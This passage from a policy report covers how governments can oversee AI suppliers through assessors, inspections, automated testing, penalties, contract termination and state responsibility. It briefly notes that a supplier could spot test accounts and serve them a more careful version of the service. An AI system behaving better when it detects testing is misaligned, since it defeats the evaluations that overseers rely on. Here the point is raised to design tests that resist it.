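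Third-party assessments remained suspended in November. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that a memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove requirements for these assessments and keep self-assessments. The Pentagon also continues some assessments of its own. A reform task force has since outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person firm, told Congress that the task force saw most promise in marking sensitive information more clearly, which would reduce the number of firms that need a third-party assessment. His firm was quoted almost $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs.

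Some prime contractors still require their subcontractors to hold certificates from outside assessors. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that only 23.3 percent of primes in a survey by Redspin, itself an assessor, said they were relaxing the requirement. Prime contractors can therefore keep outside checks in place through their subcontracts after the government stops asking for them.

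Anyone planning independent assessments of AI suppliers should count the qualified assessors before setting a start date. The first round should cover services that affect people's liberty, safety or income, and the next should begin only when the assessors have caught up. The body that accredits assessors also needs oversight, since a Pentagon audit found weaknesses in the vetting of assessors for the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

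### FedRAMP's assessors

The FedRAMP programme for cloud security needs fewer assessors because many agencies can rely on one assessment. The cloud company hires an accredited assessor to test the system and report the results. A government official then decides whether to authorise the service. The company must also supply regular security scans and be reassessed every year.

The weakness of these assessments is that they start from a security plan that the cloud company writes. An assessor can confirm every control in the plan and still miss the biggest risk if the company left it out. In August 2025 ProPublica reported that a plan Microsoft had submitted to the Pentagon didn't mention its engineers in China, who helped maintain Pentagon systems while American escorts supervised them. The assessor of the host in the example order should therefore be free to choose which staff records to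 examine, including those of foreign subsidiaries.

FedRAMP is also only a security check. It can show that outsiders can't easily reach the ministry's prompts, but it doesn't cover whether the model answers them safely or whether the ministry had the right to send them.

### The buyer's right to test

An agency can examine the model's answers itself. The GSA clause gives the government the right to run automated assessments, in which software sends the model many prompts and scores the replies. These assessments are much cheaper than an inspection, and the agency can repeat them whenever the developer changes the model.

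If the ministry in the example order sends 3,000 prompts that try to extract personal records and none succeeds, it can be about 95 percent confident that the true success rate for prompts of that kind is below 1 in 1,000. If people send the service a million such prompts a month, that result is still consistent with almost 1,000 leaks a month. The ministry needs about 30,000 prompts with no successes to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, and even then a new trick that wasn't among the prompts could work every time.

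The ministry should run its tests through ordinary accounts at unannounced times, because a supplier that recognises a test account could give it a more careful version of the service. Even a perfect test can't show whether the host copied the data or the developer trained on it, so checking either requires records. The test results should go automatically to the government's audit office, as an evaluator's reports do, so that the agency can't quietly dismiss a failure.

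### The International Code of Conduct Association

Private security firms had a code of conduct for three years before anyone checked whether they followed it. The code, which built on the Montreux Document, opened for signature in November 2010, and more than 700 companies had signed by 2013. That September, governments, companies and civil society groups founded the International Code of Conduct Association in Geneva to oversee it. Only about 135 companies joined at the start. Signing the code had required almost nothing of companies, but members of the association had to pay dues and accept oversight.

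The three groups each hold four of the twelve seats on the board, so the industry can't outvote the others. The association supervises its members in several ways:

- **Certification.** A private auditor first certifies the company against a recognised industry standard. The association then asks for further evidence on human rights, which the commercial standard may cover thinly.
- **Monitoring.** Companies report on themselves every year. Staff compare these reports with public information and visit some operations in the field.
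- **Complaints.** Anyone who claims harm from a breach of the code can complain. The association can examine whether the company's own grievance procedure is fair and offer mediation, but it can't order compensation.
- **Sanctions.** The board can require corrective action, then suspend or expel a company that doesn't cooperate.

Expulsion mattered because some governments made membership a condition of doing business. The US State Department required it of firms competing for its worldwide contract to protect diplomats. Since 2015, Swiss law has required security companies that operate abroad from Switzerland to join the code. The Pentagon instead required its security contractors to follow an industry standard, so a company that hadn't joined could work for the Pentagon but couldn't compete for the State Department contract.

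A similar association for AI suppliers could begin with a few ministries that call for membership when they solicit bids. It would have two problems that the security association mostly avoids. First, a field visitor can watch guards at a gate and talk to their neighbours, but would learn almost nothing from looking at servers, so members would have to give the association access to their logs. Second, a few very large AI companies might supply most of the association's income, so it could hardly afford to expel them. To prevent this, the founders should cap each company's dues and have governments pay for investigations.

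### Nuclear and chemical inspectors

International inspectors have much stronger powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects civilian chemical plants, about 240 a year before the pandemic. Member states fund both bodies, which depend on treaties that oblige states to let inspectors in.

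| Power | How inspectors use it | Could it work for AI supply? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing declarations with stocks | The IAEA measures nuclear material at declared sites | For chips, yes. For models, no, because a thief can copy one and leave the original in place |
| Seals and cameras | The IAEA leaves them running between visits | They could show that chips haven't moved, but not what the chips are doing |
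| Physical samples | The IAEA wipes surfaces to collect traces of uranium | Logs are the nearest equivalent, and an operator can delete them |
| Short-notice visits | The IAEA can visit many sites with 24 hours' notice, if the state has accepted its Additional Protocol | At commercial data centres, if the operator must preserve its logs |
| Challenge inspections | A party to the chemical weapons treaty can demand an inspection anywhere in another party's territory | Perhaps at civilian sites, but almost certainly not on defence networks |

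The chemical treaty's challenge inspection is the most ambitious of these. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. To protect secrets, the state may cover equipment and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms that they choose. Yet no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 28 years. A government that requests one risks retaliation whatever the result, and embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing.

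In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency could only report the matter to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response.

States might accept international inspectors who count advanced chips, since chips are physical, expensive and made by few companies. They are very unlikely to let foreigners check whether an interior ministry respects its own limits on surveillance, so a national inspectorate is more realistic for that job. It should copy the practice of choosing at random which rooms to inspect, because a supplier with trade secrets and a ministry with classified files both have good reasons to conceal some things. The statute should require the supplier to preserve its logs from the moment an inspector gives notice, with copies held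 somewhere the supplier can't alter them.

### The White House Accord's auditors

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, signed by executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, relies on auditors whom the companies hire themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: a company operates internal controls over its models, an internal team checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees the whole system.

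Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the White House's statement that by 31 December 2026 the companies will form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The board committee "will aim to" review compliance by then, which is a weaker commitment than the others.

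Each company appoints its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and the published terms don't require the company to show it to a regulator, a customer or the public. If the auditor finds a failure, the committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* confirms that the Accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance.

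The committee's independence therefore matters, and it varies between companies. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes that elect the directors, so he could replace the members of a committee that criticised his decisions.

A ministry can still build on the Accord. In its contract with a signatory, or with an integrator that uses a signatory's model, it could require three things that the Accord leaves out: the auditor's name and fee, the full report within five days of the board receiving it, and a date for each repair. This would add little to the developer's costs, since it already has to pay for the audit. A late repair, which under the Accord leads only to an uncomfortable board meeting, would then be a breach of contract.

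The government may ask for more later. The Accord acknowledges that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. An interagency group created on 4 October is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities after about 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That would be around 1 February, the day after the deadline for minimum standards.

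### Public testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models with their own staff. Both have expertise that an ordinary ministry lacks, and neither takes fees from the companies for a favourable result. But they test by agreement with the developers and have no general power to demand a model. The system President Trump ordered in June 2026 for examining frontier models before release is also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring. A developer could therefore deny an institute access after a harsh report, as it could a private evaluator.

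The European Commission's AI Office has firmer powers. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, demand access to it and fine a developer that refuses. It gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, so it has little record of using them yet. The Commission also buys AI itself, although the staff who enforce the Act don't manage most of those purchases.

None of these bodies was set up to check government contracts. An institute may find that a model resists attack, but the integrator may install an older version, or the ministry may use the model for a forbidden search. A national inspectorate could borrow the institute's technical staff for model tests and use accountants and former procurement officials for the rest of the work. It should answer to the legislature or the audit office, because if it answered to a minister whose department buys AI, that minister could overrule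 it.

### Secret contracts

Many defence and intelligence contracts are classified, and an inspectorate can't choose to inspect a contract it doesn't know exists. Suppose a government keeps 30 of its 100 AI deployments secret, and all the breaches are among those 30. Inspectors could visit all the other 70 and find nothing wrong.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner offers a partial model for inspecting classified AI deployments. The commissioner is a senior judge whose security-cleared inspectors examine how intelligence agencies use their surveillance powers. The commissioner reports to the prime minister, who publishes the report but can leave out sensitive passages. An AI inspectorate could have a similar cleared team. The law should require every agency to enter each deployment in a classified register, and the team should choose for itself which of them to sample. The public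 version of its report could give the number of inspections, breaches and overdue repairs without naming any contract.

Suppliers could help keep the register complete. A host knows how many government accounts it runs, even in a classified region, so the team could compare the host's total with the agencies' entries. This wouldn't reveal a system that an agency runs entirely on its own chips, which an auditor would have to find through the agency's budget.

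### How many deployments to inspect

With a complete register, inspectors don't need to visit every deployment. Suppose that 5 of 100 deployments breach the standard and inspectors choose 20 at random. The chance that the first of the five escapes selection is 80 in 100. If it does, 99 deployments remain, of which 79 won't be inspected, so the chance for the second is 79 in 99, and so on:

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

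The inspectors therefore have about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one of the five deployments that breach the standard. To raise that to 90 percent, they would need to inspect 37 deployments. If only one deployment breaches the standard, inspecting 20 gives them just a 20 percent chance of finding it.

This calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise a breach. If they miss half of the breaches at the deployments they visit, the chance of finding at least one falls from 68 to about 41 percent. Inspecting 20 deployments thoroughly may then be better value than inspecting 40 quickly. Twenty inspections at $250,000 each would cost $5 million. If all 100 deployments were the size of the example order, the government would spend $4 billion a year on them, and the inspections would add about 0.13 percent to that.

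A purely random sample is also as likely to include a chatbot for library opening hours as a system that flags parents to child protection officers. Inspectors could visit the most dangerous deployments every year and choose the rest at random. They should keep some random visits in every category, or suppliers will learn which services nobody checks.

### When cheating pays

The 68 percent figure is the inspectors' chance of finding something. A particular supplier that cheats faces only a 20 percent chance of a visit that year, and this is the number that affects its decision. For a supplier that cares only about money, cheating pays if

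*money saved > chance of getting caught × penalty*

Suppose the integrator in the example order can save $1 million a year by skipping the tests it promised to run on new versions of the model.

| Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed to make cheating unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than $20 million |
| 10% | More than $10 million |
| 20% | More than $5 million |
| 50% | More than $2 million |

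If inspectors visit a fifth of deployments and miss half the breaches there, the integrator has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, and the penalty has to exceed $10 million to deter it. That is almost half of its yearly $22 million, but it could probably pay. The evaluator, which earns $2 million from the order, might go bankrupt before paying that much. A larger penalty won't deter a firm that could never pay it, so small suppliers need more frequent checks. Protecting employees who report cheating also raises the chance of getting caught, and costs much less than another team of inspectors.

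In November 2026 two related defence contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that they had claimed payment from January 2018 to October 2024 without meeting cybersecurity requirements, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). If a firm in that position had a 20 percent chance of getting caught over that period, its expected penalty was $2.6 million, or about $380,000 a year. Neglecting security would have been profitable if it saved more than that, leaving aside legal fees and lost business.

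If inspectors visit a new random fifth of suppliers every year, a supplier that cheats throughout a five-year contract has a 67 percent chance of at least one visit. But even a guaranteed inspection would do little to deter a supplier that expects a ministry dependent on its services to forgive the breach.

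## Correcting a breach, penalising it and ending the contract

Most contracts allow a ministry several milder responses to a breach before it ends the contract, so it can act against a supplier it depends on without losing the service. The usual American sequence is below. The contracting officer can begin it alone, but a court decides on damages for false claims and a separate official decides on debarment.

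| Step | Who decides | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice | Contracting officer | Which duty the supplier has broken |
| Time to correct | Contracting officer | That the supplier missed the deadline for a repair |
| Suspended use | The agency | Nothing, under the GSA clause |
| Withheld payment | The agency | That the service doesn't meet the contract |
| Termination for cause | Contracting officer, with an appeal to a board or court | A breach serious enough to justify ending the contract |
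| Damages for false claims | A court | That the supplier knowingly hid a failure that mattered to payment |
| Debarment | A separate debarment official | That the firm probably did what the agency alleges, and can't be trusted with new contracts |

An agency needn't take the steps in this order. If a model is leaking personal records, the agency can suspend its use first and send the notice later that day.

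### Notice and time to correct

The GSA's March draft required a contractor to pay decommissioning costs (the costs of shutting a service down) if the agency terminated the contract for cause over the unbiased AI principles. It gave the contractor no time to correct the problem and no right to an explanation. Under the June draft, as Crowell & Moring describe it, the contractor owed these costs only if it failed to fix the problem after a specific written notice, and the government had to disclose enough information for the contractor to understand the finding. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, asked the GSA to define the length of the cure period, the time a contractor has to fix the problem.

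This protection may not be in the final clause. FedScoop's summary of that clause covers suspension and decommissioning costs but mentions no notice-and-cure step, and the GSA removed most of the neutrality rules that the step was part of. Suppliers still have some protection from the general rules on commercial contracts, which have long required a cure notice, normally giving at least ten days, before termination for cause unless the reason is late delivery. But Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports that the administration has also proposed new termination rules, so a supplier should ask for a cure period in the contract itself.

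Ten days suits some breaches better than others. A supplier can correct a late notice in an afternoon but can't retrieve a leaked record at all. The integrator in the example order may struggle to fix a weakened safeguard. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a prime contractor may be unable to repair a model it doesn't own. But the integrator can usually go back to the previous version within hours if the developer still offers it, so the contract should make the developer keep each old version available for perhaps 90 days after a change. If every version has the flaw, the integrator will have to filter the model's answers or switch off the affected feature.

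### Suspending use and withholding payment

The GSA narrowed most of the clause between June and September, but it widened the government's power to suspend use of a model. The June draft allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". The final clause allows it "at any time", without that limit.

An agency needs to be able to suspend a model before anyone has established whose fault a leak was, but an official could use the same power to put pressure on a supplier. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the final clause's accuracy duty leaves some room for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". Suspending the model without giving a reason would be an easy way to do that. A drafter can make the power harder to abuse without delaying its use by requiring a written reason within two days, and by ending the suspension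 after 30 days unless the contracting officer has sent a notice of breach.

The contract should also specify who pays during a suspension. The integrator in the example order owes the other three firms $18 million a year, or about $49,000 a day, whether or not the ministry uses the service. If the ministry turns out to be wrong about the breach, it should pay the normal fee for the days of the suspension; otherwise, the integrator should bear the loss.

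Withholding payment is less disruptive. Under the GSA's commercial terms in Koses' memorandum, payment is due ten days after the billing office receives a proper invoice or the agency accepts the service, whichever is later, so an agency can delay payment by refusing to accept work that doesn't meet the contract. The amount withheld should match the failure. Suppose the integrator skips $1 million a year of promised tests. Those tests make up about $83,000 of its $3.3 million monthly invoice, and the integrator would struggle to argue that it had earned that part. If the ministry withheld the whole invoice, the integrator might stop paying the cloud host, and the ministry could lose the service.

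### Termination and the 25 percent cap

After a termination for cause, the agency doesn't pay for work it hasn't accepted, and it may claim the extra cost of a replacement. The supplier can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. The government must then prove that the breach justified termination. If it can't, the board or court treats the contract as terminated for convenience, and the government pays the supplier's defined costs.

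The final GSA clause does keep a cap on decommissioning costs. FedScoop reports that after a for-cause termination, a contractor's liability for these costs can't exceed 25 percent of the value of the affected task or delivery order (an individual purchase under a larger contract). If the ministry terminates the $40 million example order for cause and shutting down the service costs $14 million, the contractor is liable for at most $10 million of that.

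| How the order ends | Integrator pays | Ministry pays |
|---|---|---|
| For cause, one-year order of $40 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| For cause, three-year order of $120 million | $14 million | Nothing |
| For convenience | Nothing | $14 million |

If the cap is based on the order's full value, as in the middle row, it would be $30 million. The same breach could then cost the integrator $4 million more just because the ministry placed one long order instead of three short ones. A drafter should base the cap on a year's price so that the order's length doesn't matter. The cap also appears to cover only decommissioning, so it wouldn't limit other claims against the integrator, including the cost of a more expensive replacement.

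The difference between the first and last rows is $10 million, so the integrator has a strong incentive to contest the finding of cause. The ministry needs dated notices, test results and copies of the logs before it terminates the contract.

An agency can also let a contract run out. Many American contracts last a year and give the government options to extend them. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) notes that the GSA can decline to extend a Federal Supply Schedule contract if the supplier hasn't accepted new terms. The agency doesn't have to prove a breach, and the supplier has few grounds for appeal. This is often the simplest way to drop a poor supplier, but it's of little use early in the term.

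### How a broken promise becomes a false claim

The False Claims Act of 1863 lets the US government recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. The government must show that its case is more likely true than not, but it doesn't have to prove that the supplier intended to cheat, because "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth.

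A breach leads to this penalty only if the supplier claimed payment while misstating or hiding a material failure, meaning one that could naturally influence the decision to pay. Governments can try to settle in advance what counts as material. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026), written about the March draft, reports that the White House budget office has declared compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", and warns that every invoice from a non-compliant supplier could then carry a penalty. One of its examples is a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and would have been vouching for an AI provider whose standard terms it couldn't negotiate.

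In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant to whether a violation is material, but not sufficient to prove it. If an agency regularly pays in full despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation wasn't material. A ministry that keeps paying because it can't do without its supplier may therefore lose this remedy too. If it learns that the integrator has skipped the tests and still pays the whole invoice, the integrator's lawyers will argue that the tests never mattered. Withholding the $83,000 a month would protect the later claim.

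So far the best guide to how the Act might apply to AI is cybersecurity, where the Justice Department has settled a series of cases:

| Supplier | Date | Sum | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Left an inflated security score uncorrected |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Did Pentagon work on a system without required security controls |
| Illumina | July 2025 | $9.8 million | Sold agencies gene-sequencing systems with software vulnerabilities |
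| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | Submitted a false security score |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | Claimed payment without meeting security requirements |

These cases were settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The Illumina case is the closest to AI because it concerned a product. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not anybody had exploited the vulnerabilities. Under that theory, a developer that knew its model would reveal personal records, but said it would not, could be liable even if no records had leaked.

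The Act also covers anyone who causes another firm to make a false claim. If the developer in the example order signs a false attestation and the integrator relies on it to bill the ministry, the government can sue the developer directly, even though it has no contract with the developer. An integrator that honestly believed the attestation and had no reason to doubt it wouldn't be liable.

Suppose the integrator itself certifies on each of its 12 monthly invoices that it has run the tests. The penalty range set in 2025 is $14,308 to $28,619 per claim.

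- Three times the $1 million of missing tests is $3 million.
- Twelve penalties come to between $171,696 and $343,428.
- The total is about $3.2 million to $3.3 million.

If the ministry also terminates the contract for cause, the integrator's total cost rises to a little over $13 million, more than half of what it keeps from the order in a year.

The damages alone are a weak deterrent. An integrator that saves $1 million and risks paying $3.3 million profits on average unless the chance of getting caught is above about 30 percent, and the inspections described earlier gave a 10 percent chance. The Act compensates by rewarding insiders. A whistleblower who brings a successful case receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, and the one in the MORSECORP case received $851,000.

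The penalties can also have little to do with the harm. If the integrator billed daily, the same deception would bring 365 penalties, worth $5.2 million to $10.4 million. The measure of damages matters even more, because a court that considered an untested service worthless could triple the whole $40 million. A drafter can reduce the uncertainty by pricing the important duties separately, which gives the court a figure for what the government lost. The drafter can also call only a few duties "material", because a court will probably give the word less weight if the contract applies it to every reporting deadline.

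### Debarment

Debarment is meant to protect the government from an untrustworthy firm, not to punish the firm for past misconduct. A supplier that has replaced the responsible managers and fixed its controls can therefore sometimes avoid it. In the United States, debarment usually lasts no more than three years.

At the GSA, the contracting officer can only recommend debarment. Under Koses' memorandum, a Suspension and Debarment Official makes the decision, and poor performance may justify debarment if it persists or affects several contracts. The firm has 30 days to respond to a proposed debarment and may request the evidence and a meeting, which must take place within 20 days. If important facts are still in dispute, the official arranges a hearing with witnesses, normally within 45 days, and written findings follow within another 20. A contested case can therefore take about four months.

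Under the general federal rules, however, a firm normally can't win new contracts once an agency proposes to debar it. A firm that clears its name after four months may have missed several competitions. The memorandum limits a more informal kind of debarment by telling contracting officers not to keep rejecting a firm for the same past performance.

Debarment doesn't cancel existing contracts, so a ministry can keep its service while the government bars the integrator from new work. A three-year debarment might put the evaluator out of business, but a cloud host would probably survive one. The host might never face debarment, because agencies can make exceptions for compelling reasons and the Pentagon had only four firms on its main cloud contract.

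### When the government breaks the contract

A supplier has far weaker remedies against the government. Suppose the interior ministry in the example order searches 40,000 protesters' phone records, although the contract forbids it, and the developer learns of this from a newspaper. Suppose too that the contract doesn't provide for the independent judge in version B of the permitted-use terms.

Under American rules, the developer can't bring its own claim, because its contract is with the integrator. It has to persuade the integrator to complain about a customer worth $22 million a year. The integrator must then submit the claim to the contracting officer, who works for the agency being accused, before going to a board or court. Meanwhile, the GSA's terms forbid suspending the service unless the contract allows it.

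The integrator also has to prove a use it may never have seen. If its commercial terms include a right to audit the customer, the GSA's terms let it audit the agency at its own expense. The GSA's terms treat an audit as a way to find unpaid charges, which the agency can dispute and needn't pay until the dispute ends. That works for a software company whose customer bought 400 licences and installed 500 copies, but a forbidden search creates no unpaid charge for an audit to find.

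Even a supplier with good evidence would win little. The ministry has paid for the service in full, so the integrator has hardly any financial loss to recover. A court can order the government to stop only when a statute explicitly allows it, and agency guidance must authorise any binding arbitration. The boards and the Court of Federal Claims can sometimes rule on what a disputed term means without awarding money. Such a ruling would help the integrator most, but it might come years after the search.

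Secrecy can prevent even that. In 1991 the US Navy terminated a contract for the A-12 stealth aircraft for default and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The contractors, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics, replied that the government had withheld secret technical knowledge they needed. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that if state secrets make such a defence impossible to try, the courts should leave both sides where they stood. The Navy therefore couldn't recover its payments through the courts, and the contractors couldn't recover their costs. The parties settled in 2014. If a supplier alleged that a government was secretly misusing its model, the same approach would allow the misuse to continue.

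A permitted-use term therefore needs its own remedy, such as a referral to the judge in version B. The contract should let the judge order the ministry to stop the breach, delete the results and open the relevant logs. It could also let a supplier leave after a second confirmed breach, provided it gives six months' notice and hands over the ministry's data. This would be slower than Microsoft's withdrawal of services from the Israeli military, but no ministry would suddenly lose a critical system.

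The duty to keep performing has to bind subcontractors too. Otherwise, the developer could use its own terms to close the integrator's account, and the integrator would be in breach because it could no longer provide the service.

### The British system

British law gives suppliers somewhat better treatment in a dispute and threatens dishonest ones with less.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
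| Who debars | An agency's debarment official | A minister |
| Usual maximum length | Three years | Five years |
| False certification | Triple damages and a penalty per claim | Ordinary damages, or prosecution for fraud |
| Record of poor performance | Ratings that officials share | A public notice in serious cases |
| Court orders against the government for breach of contract | Only where a statute allows them | No injunction against the Crown, but a court can declare the parties' rights |

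Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, a supplier can face exclusion from other contracts if its breach led to termination, damages or a settlement, or if it failed to improve after a warning. Before adding a firm to the debarment list, the minister must notify it and wait eight working days, during which the firm can ask a court to suspend the decision. In the United States, a firm normally loses access to new government contracts as soon as it receives notice of a proposed debarment.

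The Act also lets the buyer end a contract if a subcontractor becomes excludable, but the buyer must first give the prime contractor a reasonable chance to replace that subcontractor. In the example order, the ministry could have the developer removed and keep the other three firms.

Britain has no general equivalent of the False Claims Act's triple damages or its rewards for whistleblowers. A British integrator that skipped $1 million of tests might only have to repay the $1 million, so to deter this the government would need a high chance of catching it or an agreed penalty in the contract. Suppliers also lack an adequate remedy when a government misuses their product. Standard British government terms often let a supplier end the contract over a large unpaid bill, but not over a ministry's breach of a permitted-use term.

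### Export, deletion and fine-tuned models

The GSA clause contains useful exit terms. According to Legal 500, contractors must help the agency export and move its data in open or standard machine-readable formats, provide suitable interfaces and avoid restrictions that would materially impair the move. If a provider retires a model, the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the successor. Best efforts don't guarantee that the successor will be available or do the ministry's work as well.

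Fine-tuned models are harder to move than data. MeriTalk reports that the government owns custom developments made for it, while the contractor keeps the underlying model. Suppose the developer has fine-tuned its model on 50,000 of the ministry's old case files. The ministry may own the changes, but it usually can't use them elsewhere, because a closed model usually runs only on machines the developer controls or has approved. The ministry should therefore collect what it would need to repeat the work on another model: the 50,000 files in their final cleaned form, the instructions given to the model, and a set of test cases with correct answers. If it uses an open-weight model, it can take the fine-tuned weights.

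Data can also be deleted too early when a contract ends. The supplier's logs may be the only proof of a breach, and the GSA clause may require the supplier to delete the government data in them. Under the general federal rules on termination, reproduced in Schwabe's *Termination of Contracts* (2025), a prime contractor that receives a termination notice must normally end the related subcontracts. If the integrator promptly ended its contract with the host, the ministry's data could be lost.

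A six-month transition for the example order could run as follows:

1. On the first day, the contracting officer orders the integrator in writing to preserve all logs and data and to keep the host under contract.
2. In the first two months, the ministry exports its data, and the new supplier adapts the instructions to the new model.
3. For the next three months, both services handle the same cases, and the evaluator compares their mistakes.
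4. In the last month, the ministry switches over, checks that it can read the exported data and keeps any logs it needs as evidence. Only then does the old supplier delete its copies.

The old supplier has little reason to cooperate, so the contract should oblige it to keep supplying at the existing price for up to six months after a termination notice. The US government also allowed the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's models.

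### The cost of having no replacement

If both services run for six months, the ministry pays an extra $20 million. Its $4 million share of the decommissioning costs brings the total cost of leaving to $24 million. The integrator can work out that the ministry won't spend $24 million over $1 million of missing tests, so a threat to terminate won't make the integrator run them.

A tested standby makes the ministry's threat to leave more believable. Suppose the ministry pays $1 million a year to keep a second model connected to the service, and the evaluator checks it every quarter. If that cuts the overlap to one month, the extra payment falls from $20 million to $3.3 million and the total cost of leaving falls to $7.3 million. Over a three-year order, the standby costs $3 million and saves $16.7 million if the ministry has to switch. The expected saving exceeds the cost if the chance of switching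 during the order is above 18 percent, without counting any improvement in the integrator's behaviour.

Smaller ministries could share a standby model, as they could share an evaluator. An open-weight model is a good candidate even if it is somewhat weaker, because its publisher can't withdraw a copy the ministry already holds. The standby should also run on a different company's cloud. If the same company hosts both models, the ministry can replace the developer but still depends on the host.

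## Assigning responsibility when the AI is misused

A ministry can penalize a supplier or terminate its contract, but neither step compensates people harmed by the service, who usually have no contract with the ministry or its suppliers. Whom they should be able to sue depends on what went wrong.

| What happened | Example | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| The government misuses a sound system | Police use it to find a critic's contacts | The government |
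| A supplier delivers a defective or non-compliant system | It names the wrong man as a suspect because the integrator skipped its tests | The government to the victim, then the supplier to the government |
| An outsider abuses access | A thief uses an official's password to find a witness's address | Whoever failed to take reasonable precautions |

In the first case, officials chose the purpose, and better engineering wouldn't have changed that purpose. If the supplier had to pay, the government could pass on the cost of its own decision. In the second case, the officials may have acted in good faith, but the man they arrested can't tell which of four firms caused the mistake. The ministry has the contracts and the logs, so it should compensate him and then recover the money from the firm at fault.

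The thief in the third case is guilty but will probably never be found. Liability should depend on fault, because making a firm pay for every break-in would punish it for attacks that no reasonable security could stop. The ministry should pay if an official shared the password, and the host should pay if it failed to fix a known vulnerability. The cases can overlap, for example when a thief exploits a weakness that the developer had discovered but not disclosed.

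### When a state answers for its contractor

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Courts treat much of their content as binding custom, although the articles aren't a treaty. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Article 3 adds that a national law permitting the conduct is no excuse. The search of 40,000 protesters' records could therefore break a human rights treaty even if it was lawful at home.

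When an official runs the search, Article 4 makes it an act of the state, and it doesn't matter who built the software. A private firm's conduct normally isn't the state's, but there are exceptions:

- **Article 5** covers a firm that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that runs a prison and disciplines the inmates. A firm whose AI system grants or refuses visas under a statute would probably qualify. A cloud host wouldn't, since storing files isn't a governmental power.
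- **Article 8** covers a firm that acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has required effective control of the particular operation since its *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986, so paying for a service and setting performance targets isn't enough.
- **Article 11** covers conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

The choice between Articles 5 and 8 matters most when a contractor disobeys. Under Article 7, the state is responsible for an Article 5 firm's conduct even if the firm exceeds its authority or ignores instructions, as long as it is acting in its official capacity. Article 7 doesn't mention firms that fall only under Article 8, so if the integrator's analyst runs a search that the ministry didn't request, the state may have a good defence. It could still be responsible for failing to supervise the analyst,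 because human rights law also requires states to protect people from private abuse. Maddocks similarly points out that the personal criminal liability of contractors at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq, did not settle whether the state that hired them was responsible.

Article 16 covers help from one state to another. Suppose country B lends its own AI system to country A, whose police use it to hunt journalists. B is responsible if it knew the circumstances and the hunt would also have been wrongful if B had done it. Under the Commission's commentary, B must also have meant to facilitate the act, a requirement that isn't in the article's text. Moynihan (2016), in a paper for the think tank Chatham House, calls the required degree of knowledge or intent a difficult issue.

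A sale by a private developer in B is not B's act, so Article 16 doesn't apply to it. B's decision to license the export is an official act, but whether a licence counts as assistance is debatable. B could hardly deny knowledge if its licensing file contained credible reports that A's police were hunting journalists. Requiring licensing officials to collect such reports would therefore make Article 16 easier to apply.

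### When a firm or its staff assisted the abuse

The Commission's articles don't bind companies or their employees. Criminal law can, but courts disagree about what an accomplice must have known or intended. The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda required only that the accomplice knew the help would assist a crime. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires help given "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Case Matrix Network quotes a commentary that calls this requirement stricter and traces its wording to the American Model Penal Code.

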